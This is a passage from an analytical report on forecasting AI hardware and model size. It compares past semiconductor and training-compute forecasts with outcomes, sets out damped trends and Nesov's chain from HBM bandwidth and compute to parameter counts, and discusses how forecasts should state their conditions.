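Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that looked 15 years ahead. It therefore tests expert judgement as well as trends. Its many projections included clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second.

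Clock speed had doubled with each generation of manufacturing technology. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, and designs that did less work in each cycle supplied another 1.4. The ITRS recognised that the second gain would run out, because designers had already cut a cycle from 32 gate delays to 26 (a gate delay is the time a signal takes to pass through a standard logic gate), and the practical minimum was around 14 to 16. It therefore assumed that cycles would shrink to 16 gate delays and stay there, after which clock speed would rise only as fast as transistors improved.

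This put the forecast far below the old trend. Kahng's (2002) slides about the roadmap included a scenario in which speed doubled every two years. Starting from 1.7 GHz in 2001, that would have given about 300 GHz in 2016. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) projected less than a tenth of that.

| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
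| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 |

The 2001 forecast was accurate for about three years. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, close to the projected 4.0 GHz. Then speeds nearly stopped rising. The fastest processors on sale in 2016 ran at roughly 4 to 5 GHz, so the forecast for that year was six or seven times too high.

The main cause was power, since a faster clock makes a chip hotter. The 2001 roadmap warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the period. But it still forecast rising clock speeds, and it allowed the power of a high-performance chip to grow from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 watts in 2016.

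Six years later, the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) restarted the series at 4.7 GHz and cut its growth from 17% to 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and an affordable limit of 200 watts per chip. Even the revised forecast for 2016 was about twice the actual figure.

In the industry's defence, these numbers were partly targets. The 2001 edition marked in red the targets that had no known manufacturing method yet, and called it "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain. The same caution applies to Nvidia's roadmap, which doesn't mark its least certain figures.

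Processors kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled because designers put more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. The 2001 roadmap had also projected that the number of cores would double with each generation. A similar shift could happen with AI hardware, where a system's total memory can grow through additional packages while memory per package stays flat. A forecast that extended the trend in total memory might then hold, even though one for memory per package would fail.

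### Training compute

AI has its own example of a growth rate estimated from a short series. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) of 15 well-known AI systems. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold each year.

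OpenAI gave reasons for expecting the trend to continue, including new AI chips and better ways to use many chips at once. It warned that cost would eventually limit growth, but considered absolute limits far away, because the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at tenfold growth a year, a $5 million purchase would have grown to $1 trillion in just over five years if chips had not become cheaper. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long such growth could last.

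In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems, about eight times as many as the earlier study, and found that training compute doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also found that it doubled about every ten months in a separate group of especially large models, which began with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2015.

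| Sample | Systems | Doubling time in months (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 | 11.5-fold |
| Larger dataset, same years | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 9.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3-fold |

The second row suggests that OpenAI's result depended more on which years and models it covered than on how many systems it included. The row comes from *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, a version of one of the 2022 paper's appendices, which refitted the larger dataset over nearly the same years as OpenAI's. Doubling the number of systems barely changed the result. Adding later years did change it, as did treating the largest models as a separate trend. A chip forecaster who adds more products from 2020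 to 2026 may likewise gain little, since they all come from the same short period.

Two programs near the end of OpenAI's series also made the trend line steeper. A reader commented on the post that AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and that AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master later that year. AlphaGo Zero then kept the record for almost four years. Someone who replied agreed that both programs were probably off-trend.

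If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown almost 18,000-fold between October 2017 and October 2021. The largest model of late 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, used four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large, so starting from it exaggerates the error, but a forecaster who extended the trend from the newest record would have started there too.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of concluding too early that a trend has ended. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Lyzhov argued that growth in compute had stalled, since GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. That comparison implied a doubling time of more than two years. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute of frontier language models has since grown about 10,000-fold, or fivefold a year. Doubling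 every two years would have given roughly a tenfold increase.

Growing fivefold a year means doubling every 5.2 months, which is close to the main estimate from 2022. Extending that trend therefore worked well for more than four years. The trend was based on 12 years of data, while the two estimates that failed badly were based on about five years and two years. The separate trend for large-scale models, which would have been the obvious choice for forecasting the frontier, turned out too slow. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that they were not confident the large-scale trend was distinct and that its slower growth might be noise.

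### Whether experts do better

The ITRS forecasts are a mixed result for experts. Its engineers were badly wrong about clock speed, but less wrong than extending the historical trend would have been, because they knew which source of growth was about to run out. Specialists have also been more accurate than Nvidia's own figures. SemiAnalysis, for example, predicted that Rubin's bandwidth would be lower than Nvidia had stated, months before Nvidia revised its figure.

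Expert judgement did worse on recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

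Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

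Todd's account of his own mistakes is the most useful part for trend forecasters. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

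Forecasters of memory bandwidth face a similar choice between growth of 52% a year, the rate since the A100, and about 30%, the rate in the longer flagship record. Todd's experience is a fair warning against assuming that the slower rate is the safe one, but it doesn't establish that the faster rate will prove more accurate for chips. The forecasts he discusses concern benchmarks, revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete and its use at work, not memory, bandwidth or interconnect. They also cover one 18-month period in which many measures of AI progress rose together, so they are closer to one independent observation than to a dozen.

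AI capabilities and hardware can move in different directions, because better algorithms and larger training budgets improve models without any change in the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have produced a forecast almost six times too high, during much of the period when AI forecasters were underestimating AI progress. Strong demand for AI can even limit memory per package when HBM is scarce.

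Some AI forecasts have been too fast, including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

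### Damping a trend

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between extending a trend at full speed and ignoring it. In 1985, the forecasting researchers Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a damped trend, which starts near the recent growth rate and slows a little at each step. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast *h* steps ahead is

latest value + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × average growth per step.

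The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend continues at its original rate, and at φ = 0 the forecast stays flat. At φ = 0.8 each step adds 80% as much growth as the one before, so total future growth never exceeds four steps' worth at the original rate.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, advise forecasters to be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the past and present. They recommend toning down a trend when the series is unstable, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, or when short-term and long-term trends disagree. Nvidia's bandwidth series is a good candidate for toning down because it is short and its recent growth is much faster than the long-run rate.

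The following forecasts apply damping to bandwidth per package, with one step per two-year generation. The 2026 forecasts use only the A100, H100 and B200, while the 2030 forecasts also use Rubin. Software normally estimates φ from the data, but four chips are far too few for that, so the values here are assumptions.

| Damping factor φ | Forecast for 2026 (TB/s) | Forecast for 2030 (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
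| 1 (no damping) | 18.1 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 16.7 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 15.4 | 64 |
| 0 (no change) | 8 | 19.2 |

Damping at φ = 0.8 would have made the 2026 forecast 20% too low, compared with 6% for the full trend. Bandwidth grew slightly faster from the B200 to Rubin than in the two earlier steps. The damped forecast would have been closer if Rubin had shipped with less than about 16.7 TB per second, and Nvidia first announced 13 TB per second.

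Damping makes a forecast less accurate whenever growth continues at its recent rate or speeds up, as it did for AI benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026. For 2030, a damping factor of 0.8 will be more accurate than the full trend if bandwidth is below about 81 TB per second, which means growth of less than 43% a year. That seems more likely than not, since most of Rubin's gain came from a one-time doubling of connections per stack and the longer record points to about 55 TB per second. If the next two generations bring gains as large as the last three did, the full trend will be more accurate.

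Damping also can't predict that a trend will stop. If the ITRS had started from 1.7 GHz in 2001 and damped a doubling every two years with φ = 0.8, it would have forecast 15 GHz for 2015. The undamped trend gives 216 GHz, so damping would have removed most of the error, but the forecast would still have been at least three times too high.

A forecaster who knows of a physical limit may do better to build it into the forecast. In its GPU study, Epoch AI extended the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reached an estimated limit, then held that quantity constant. The model predicted that progress in the speed of conventional GPUs would stop between 2027 and 2035. But the clock-speed forecast also included a limit, on the work done in each cycle, and power stopped the trend before that limit was reached.

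## From a hardware trend to a forecast of model size

Forecasting the size of AI models from a trend in chip memory or bandwidth requires further assumptions about how operators serve a model, how much computing power companies can use for training and how much text they have to train on. Vladimir Nesov makes a forecast of this kind in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. He expects the largest models to have about 10 trillion parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031.

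For each year, Nesov estimates the largest model that the available hardware can serve at a reasonable speed and the model size that makes the best use of the computing power available for training. The smaller of the two limits how large the model can be.

### How many racks a model can use

The hardware limit depends on how long an accelerator takes to read all of its HBM once. The processor reads its stacks in parallel, so the read time is one stack's capacity divided by its bandwidth. A Rubin stack holds 36 GB and supplies 2.75 TB per second, based on the 22 TB per second per package that Nvidia gave at launch, so a full read takes 13 milliseconds. A Blackwell Ultra stack also holds 36 GB but supplies only 1 TB per second, so a full read takes 36 milliseconds.

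Nesov then sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that operators use speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses the next few tokens and the model checks the guesses in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, it can take at most

3 ÷ 80 = 37.5 milliseconds.

Each pass has to read nearly all of the model's weights, even in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens in a large batch use different experts. The total number of parameters therefore matters, not just the number active for each token.

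When a model is too big for one rack, operators can place its first layers in one rack, the next layers in another, and so on. Each token then passes through the racks in sequence, an arrangement called a pipeline. A longer pipeline holds a larger model but takes longer to produce a token.

Nesov gives half of each rack's HBM to weights and half to the KV cache. Let *T* be the time for a full read of the HBM and *N* the number of racks. Reading the weights in every rack takes *N* × *T*/2. The cache takes only *T*/2 in total, however long the pipeline is, because each rack works on just one *N*th of the conversations at a time. The condition is therefore

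(*N* + 1) × *T*/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds.

For Rubin, *T* is 13 milliseconds, so *N* + 1 can be at most 5.8 and a model can use four racks. With Blackwell Ultra, it can use only one.

### From racks to parameters

Each parameter takes four bits, or half a byte, in Nesov's calculation. Since weights also get half of the HBM, the two halves cancel, and the limit is one parameter for every byte of HBM in the pipeline. Four Oberon racks of Rubin give

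4 × 20.7 TB = 83 trillion parameters.

Nesov assumes that companies have installed enough of a new system about a year after its release, so this is the limit for 2027.

For 2028 he uses Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks. He had already discounted Nvidia's 1 TB per package to 768 GB, because he expected 12 layers of memory per stack instead of 16. With 144 packages, a rack has 110.6 TB. Its stacks are larger than Rubin's but also faster, so a full read again takes about 13 milliseconds and the pipeline can again have four racks:

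4 × 110.6 TB = 442 trillion parameters.

These limits depend on several choices unrelated to hardware trends. This report's own calculations below vary one input at a time for Rubin. They use its current bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second, at which reading all of its memory takes 15 milliseconds.

| Change to the inputs | Racks in sequence | Limit (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 83 |
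| 40 tokens per second instead of 80 | 9 | 187 |
| Two tokens per pass instead of three | 2 | 41 |
| Eight bits per parameter instead of four | 4 | 41 |
| 13 TB per second, as first announced | 2 | 41 |

Because the number of racks must be a whole number, a small error can have no effect or a large one. Nvidia's cut from 22 to 19.2 TB per second leaves the limit at 83 trillion, but only just, since *N* + 1 is now exactly five. At 18 TB per second, a model could use only three racks, and the limit would fall by a quarter.

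The calculation also leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and on sending data between racks. Nesov expects that a system designed for 80 tokens per second would produce perhaps 60 in practice.

### The size that training compute supports

In most years Nesov's hardware limit is well above his forecast, because training compute limits the model first. For 2026 he assumes a training run equivalent to three months on 200,000 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' peak speed:

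200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Nesov estimates that the best balance is about 120 tokens per active parameter for a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. This gives

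6 × 120 × (active parameters)² = 1.3 × 10²⁷,

or 1.3 trillion active parameters and roughly 10 trillion in total. Because the active parameters are squared, four times as much compute supports a model only twice as large.

For 2028, Nesov raises the ratio of total to active parameters, which he calls sparsity, from 8 to 30, and his estimate of the best number of training tokens per active parameter to 240. His estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would ideally train 3.7 trillion active parameters on 900 trillion tokens, but he assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens are available. He splits this 4.5-fold shortfall equally, so the developer repeats the text 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger. The result is 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

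| Year | Training compute (operations) | Active parameters (trillion) | Total parameters (trillion) | Hardware limit (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 | not estimated |

Compute is the binding limit in 2026, 2028 and 2031. Nesov didn't estimate the newest hardware for 2031, but the systems he expects in 2030 could already serve a model of 1.4 quadrillion parameters. That forecast depends heavily on the shortage of text, which makes the model about four times larger than it would be with unlimited text.

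Hardware still affects the forecast through sparsity. A 2027 model with a sparsity of 30 would need 96 trillion parameters, more than the limit of 83 trillion, so Nesov keeps sparsity at 8 that year. The Kyber racks make a sparsity of 30 possible in 2028. Total parameters grow 24-fold from 2026 to 2028, with a factor of about six coming from active parameters and almost four from the increase in sparsity.

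Server hardware limited model size more than training compute did in 2024. Nesov estimates that training compute would have supported a model of 4.2 trillion parameters, but that servers with H100s or H200s could handle only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at the target speed.

### If Rubin Ultra is smaller

The reported changes to Rubin Ultra and Kyber would remove the hardware on which the 2028 limit is based. Suppose Nvidia ships 192 GB packages in 72-package Oberon racks. Nesov has not published a calculation for this case, so the one here is original but uses his method.

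Such a rack would have 13.8 TB of HBM, exactly an eighth of the 110.6 TB that Nesov assumed. But smaller stacks take less time to read. At Rubin's 19.2 TB per second, a full read of 192 GB takes 10 milliseconds, so *N* + 1 can be up to 7.5 and the pipeline can have six racks:

6 × 13.8 TB = 83 trillion parameters.

This is the same limit as for Rubin in 2027, and about a third of the 240 trillion that Nesov forecasts for 2028.

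The limit falls less than memory per rack because it depends mainly on bandwidth. If the number of racks didn't have to be whole, substituting *T* = capacity ÷ bandwidth into Nesov's condition would give

limit = (0.075 seconds × rack bandwidth) − rack capacity,

with one parameter per byte. Adding memory without adding bandwidth would even lower the limit slightly. A forecaster who used this chain would therefore need a good forecast of bandwidth more than one of capacity, at least for models that have to reply quickly.

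The smaller system has half as many packages per rack as the Kyber design, half as many stacks per package and a third less bandwidth per stack, so each rack has one-sixth of the bandwidth. Faster memory would recover some of the loss. With the improved HBM4 that TrendForce describes as one option, the pipeline could have seven or eight racks and the limit would be 97 to 111 trillion. A 256 GB package with eight-layer HBM4E would raise the limit to between 129 and 147 trillion, still well short of 240 trillion.

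Longer pipelines also make the method's omissions more serious, because data has to move between racks more often. If the resulting delays kept the pipeline to four racks, the limit with 192 GB packages would be 55 trillion parameters.

A company that had already trained a 240-trillion-parameter model could still serve it, but would need 18 of the smaller racks in sequence. Each pass would take about 95 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 32 tokens per second.

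The developer would more likely train a different model. With the same 2 × 10²⁸ operations and the same text but a sparsity of 8, Nesov's rules give 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which would fit within the new limit. Active parameters would rise slightly, while the total would fall by two-thirds from 240 trillion. By Nesov's estimates, going from a sparsity of 8 to 30 is worth about as much as doubling training compute, so with the smaller hardware the developer would lose roughly half of its effective compute. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the fall in total parameters suggests.

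### How the dates of Nvidia's systems moved

Nesov had been forecasting the effect of Nvidia's large racks for some time before he published the full chain. Around the end of 2025, he expected Rubin Ultra racks with about 150 TB of HBM to launch in 2027, but thought companies would not have enough of them until late 2028 or 2029. He compared them with the GB200 rack, which came out in 2024 but reached gigawatt scale only in 2026.

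He also speculated that Nvidia might have a system of eight linked racks ready for the 2027 build-out. He withdrew that idea after Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, because SemiAnalysis reported that such a system would be expensive and unlikely to ship in volume. He again expected the single Kyber rack to be the next major change, with its full build-out in 2028.

*Model size scaling in 2023–2031* kept that year but reduced the rack's memory to 110.6 TB. In a later post on the cost of serving these models, Nesov accepted that Kyber might not arrive until Feynman if SemiAnalysis was right about the delay. He still based his calculations on Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks because he thought other systems would probably be able to serve a 240-trillion-parameter model by the end of 2028.

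Most of these revisions are reasonable responses to news, but the change in the build-out lag is harder to justify from the chips themselves. The earlier posts implied a lag of one to two years, whereas the model-size post assumes one year. Part of the difference is probably in how many racks count as enough, since a company needs far more to serve a flagship model to all its users than to offer it to a few at a high price. Nesov's chain uses a single lag, but the right value depends on which kind of release a forecaster means.

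### Is the hardware limit a real limit?

Readers of Nesov's posts questioned whether a model has to fit into a few closely linked systems. One pointed to DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model whose developers described serving it on at least 320 GPUs across 40 servers. If each GPU had 80 GB, together they had 25.6 TB of HBM, far more than any single server. DeepSeek's engineers spread the model's experts across many machines, which Nesov's method doesn't allow.

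Nesov agrees that his limits are soft, but doubts that this approach would work well for models much larger than a few scale-up systems. The machines have to exchange data about twice per layer, so even a short delay on the slower network between racks adds up over a pass through the model. The argument is plausible, but he gives no measurements for models of this size. DeepSeek-V3, with only about 700 billion parameters, is too small to settle the question.

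A stronger objection to a forecast based on Nvidia's racks is that other companies make larger systems. Google can link its TPUs into pods. The smallest pod of Ironwood TPUs that Nesov considers has 256 chips and about 50 TB of HBM, more than twice that of a Rubin rack. He puts a pod of the newer TPU 8i at 295 TB. Its memory takes longer to read, 33 milliseconds, so a model could use only one pod at the target speed. But applying his formula to one pod gives a limit of 295 trillion parameters, enough for the 240-trillion-parameter model.

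Nesov expects the TPU 8i build-out to finish in 2027, though he thinks Google DeepMind may be the only developer able to rely on it for a flagship model that year. By 2028 he expects further options from Google and perhaps Amazon. He also considers a hypothetical pair of linked AMD racks, which would be almost large enough. A smaller Rubin Ultra would therefore limit companies that depend on Nvidia more than it would limit the size of the world's largest model.

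### Whether developers would build models this large

Even if the hardware can serve a very large model, a developer may choose a smaller one. One reader found the jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters in two years implausibly large. Nesov replied that the jump represents only a 15-fold increase in training compute, and that sparsity and the shortage of text account for much of the growth in size.

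He also argues that companies would have little reason to make models smaller than the hardware allows. Most of the cost of serving a model comes from its active parameters and its KV cache, so inactive parameters are relatively cheap as long as the hardware has room for them. In the post on costs, he estimates that a company could sell access to the 2028 model at $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens with a gross margin of 70%. Those prices are 1.4 times what Anthropic charges for Claude Mythos 5. But the estimate assumes that operators achieve 60–70% of the hardware's theoretical speed. Nesov now thinks that about 40% may be more realistic, which would make serving considerably more expensive.

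The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is also uncertain. Another reader recommended a newer scaling law under which large training runs should use more tokens per parameter than Nesov assumes. That would mean smaller models, unless the shortage of text prevented the higher ratio.

By contrast, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) find in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that the best model size keeps growing with compute when the amount of text is fixed. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, their scaling law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla, a 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Their figure is the total across a group of models whose predictions are combined.

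This supports Nesov's assumption that scarce text leads to larger models, but not his exact rule of splitting the shortfall equally. His 200 trillion tokens are also 40 times as many as in Vegesna and colleagues' example, so his shortage is much milder. Vegesna and colleagues are also extrapolating. They report that their recommended training settings held up at 16 times the compute used to fit them, but that is still far below 10²⁹ operations.

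### Anthropic's statement on training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that tests the compute side of the chain. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Nesov's figure for the largest model of 2026 was 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 13 times as many as most of these models used.

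The comparison is imperfect because Nesov was estimating the largest model of the year, which he later identified with Mythos 5, while Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest. Anthropic may also be unusual, and OpenAI or Google could have used much more compute for models of similar ability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

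backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Nesov's estimate covers only the initial training, which makes the gap larger.

Nesov replied to backslashN on 5 December with new guesses. He thought the statement was consistent with Mythos 5 and the related Claude Fable 5 having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. He now expected the largest model that Anthropic would start training in January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 6 × 10²⁷. Both new figures are about a quarter of his earlier ones.

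He reached that result by changing several inputs together. For the Claude Opus 4 models, for example, he halved the number of chips from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of operations the same chips can do. He lowered the assumed optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters from 120 to 60, which makes a model larger for a given amount of compute. His estimate of the active parameters fell from 650 billion to 450 billion.

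Nesov didn't publish new totals for his main forecasts, but his method gives them. With 3 × 10²⁶ operations and 60 tokens per active parameter, the 2026 model has 0.9 trillion active parameters and about 7 trillion in total, down from 10 trillion. Changing only the compute would give a total of 5 trillion. With 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, the 2027 model has about 16 trillion total parameters instead of 30 trillion, and the forecast no longer includes a shortage of text for that year.

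The two changes partly cancelled because Nesov chose them to fit the same evidence. He had checked his guesses about model size against Anthropic's prices and profit margins, and serving a much smaller model would have cost too little to fit those figures. Evidence about the final result can correct errors in a chain of estimates this way, but no such evidence exists yet for the 2028 and 2031 forecasts.

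### How errors combine

In a chain of multiplications, errors are easiest to follow as factors. When text is scarce, Nesov's rules make the total number of parameters proportional to

sparsity × compute^(3/4) ÷ (text^(1/2) × tokens per active parameter^(1/4)).

The exponents determine how much an error in each input changes the result. A fourfold error in compute changes it by a factor of 2.8. A twofold error changes it by a factor of 2 if the error is in sparsity, 1.4 if it is in the amount of text, and 1.2 if it is in tokens per active parameter.

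If these ranges for the four inputs are reasonable and the errors are independent, some errors will probably make the forecast too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. To combine them, the forecaster takes the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Converting that back from a logarithm gives a combined factor of 3.7 in either direction. The 2028 forecast of 240 trillion parameters therefore has a range of 65 to 890 trillion.

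If all four errors instead change the model size in the same direction, their factors multiply, and the range widens to a factor of 9.5 in each direction, from 25 trillion to 2.3 quadrillion parameters. These ranges are illustrative, since nobody has measured the uncertainty in Nesov's inputs.

Real errors fall somewhere in between. For two errors with standard deviations *a* and *b* on a logarithmic scale, the variance of their sum is

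*a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. The last term is zero for independent errors and grows when they share a cause. Adding more steps to the chain doesn't average such errors away.

Several of Nesov's inputs could be wrong for the same reason. If investors became less willing to fund AI, companies would train with less compute and also take longer to install new racks. His assumption of 8-bit arithmetic raises his compute estimates for every year from 2024 onwards, so if it is wrong, the forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2031 are all too high. He also relies on SemiAnalysis for the timing of Nvidia's systems, the growth of global computing power and the cost of using it, so a mistake by SemiAnalysis could affect several inputs.

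A shared cause can occasionally have opposing effects. If a memory shortage led Nvidia to sell more but smaller packages, a company could have less memory per rack but more compute for training. A forecaster has to work out the direction of each effect rather than assume they will cancel.

Unlike changes to the inputs within each limit, reductions in the two limits don't multiply, because the smaller limit determines the size of the model. If compute in 2028 is a quarter of Nesov's original estimate and the best number of tokens per active parameter is half his estimate, his method gives a limit of about 100 trillion parameters. The smaller Rubin Ultra racks have a limit of 83 trillion. If both limits apply, the model can still have 83 trillion parameters. Multiplying the two reductions would wrongly give about 35 trillion.

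For a model to reach 240 trillion parameters, however, both the hardware and the compute have to be sufficient. If each had a 50% chance of being sufficient and the two were independent, the probability that both would be is 25%. Causes that affect both, such as strong investment in AI, would raise that probability towards 50%. A forecaster who ignored these causes would therefore underestimate the chance of a very large model and the chance of a disappointing one.

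## How a forecast should state its conditions

Nesov states his assumptions, so anyone can recalculate his 2028 forecast of model size without the Kyber rack. If a forecast gives only a number and a year and turns out wrong, nobody can tell whether the forecaster misjudged the trend or assumed a product that never shipped. Public bodies that forecast budgets, energy use and inflation have the same problem, and hardware forecasters can learn from their methods and mistakes.

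### Four kinds of statement

In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (2024) defines an unconditional forecast as a prediction of what is likely to happen, given everything the forecaster knows. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if certain assumptions hold, and the forecaster doesn't have to believe them.

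Bernanke uses "scenario analysis" to mean comparing several conditional forecasts. A scenario is therefore one set of assumptions and its consequences. A forecaster may choose a scenario because it is informative rather than because it is likely. A projection applies a fixed rule, such as current law or a constant growth rate, to the future, even if the forecaster expects the rule to change.

The table applies all four to the memory in a Rubin Ultra package. The two probabilities are illustrative.

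| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | There is an 18% chance that Rubin Ultra will ship with at least 500 GB. |
| Conditional forecast | If Rubin Ultra has 16 HBM stacks, there is an 80% chance that it will ship with at least 500 GB. |
| Scenario | Memory stays scarce through 2027, Nvidia uses eight stacks of eight layers, and Rubin Ultra ships with 192 GB. |
| Projection | If memory per package keeps growing at 27% a year, as it has since the A100, it will reach 352 GB in 2027. |

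One person could believe all four statements at once. The unconditional forecast can be scored whatever happens, but the conditional forecast can be scored only if Rubin Ultra has 16 stacks. The scenario has no stated probability, and the projection is correct as long as its arithmetic is. Readers get confused when they take 352 GB or 192 GB as the number the forecaster expects.

Forecasters don't use these words consistently. Bernanke himself calls the Bank's central forecast a projection. Spelling out the assumptions is therefore safer than relying on a label.

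### How public bodies state their conditions

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) warns that the long-term projections of American energy use in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) "are not predictions of what will happen". EIA models 11 cases, and the main one assumes that the laws and regulations in force in December 2025 will last until 2050. EIA now calls this case the Counterfactual Baseline instead of the Reference case, and says it "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases".

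One of the other ten cases, High Electricity Demand, extends a trend in AI hardware. EIA assumes that the number of AI servers will grow exponentially until at least 2040, and this case continues that growth to 2050. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the electricity use of data centre servers then reaches 818 billion kilowatt-hours. Readers who doubt that exponential growth will last that long know to discount this figure.

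A statute requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for the US Congress, to leave future changes in the law out of its projections. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explains that CBO's baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". They show what would happen under existing laws, so Congress can measure the effect of a new bill against them. The 2026 edition adds that CBO typically aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. The baseline is therefore a projection as far as the law is concerned, but closer to a forecast for things like wages and interest rates.

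CBO also dates its conditions. Its ten-year outlook (CBO, 2026) reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025. The economic forecast uses data and laws as of 3 December, and the budget projections include laws in place by 14 January 2026.

The Bank of England's central forecast has caused more confusion. It takes future interest rates from financial markets, and taxes and spending from announced government policy, even when the committee that sets interest rates expects something else. In February 2021, for example, the Bank projected high unemployment because it assumed that the furlough scheme, under which the government paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, was about to end. Most people expected the government to extend it. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with their energy bills.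 Bernanke notes that most people expected otherwise then, too.

He recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on its central forecast, publish alternative scenarios next to it, and be "exceptionally clear" when the committee disagreed with the assumptions. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of his recommendations. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank replaced the single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026).

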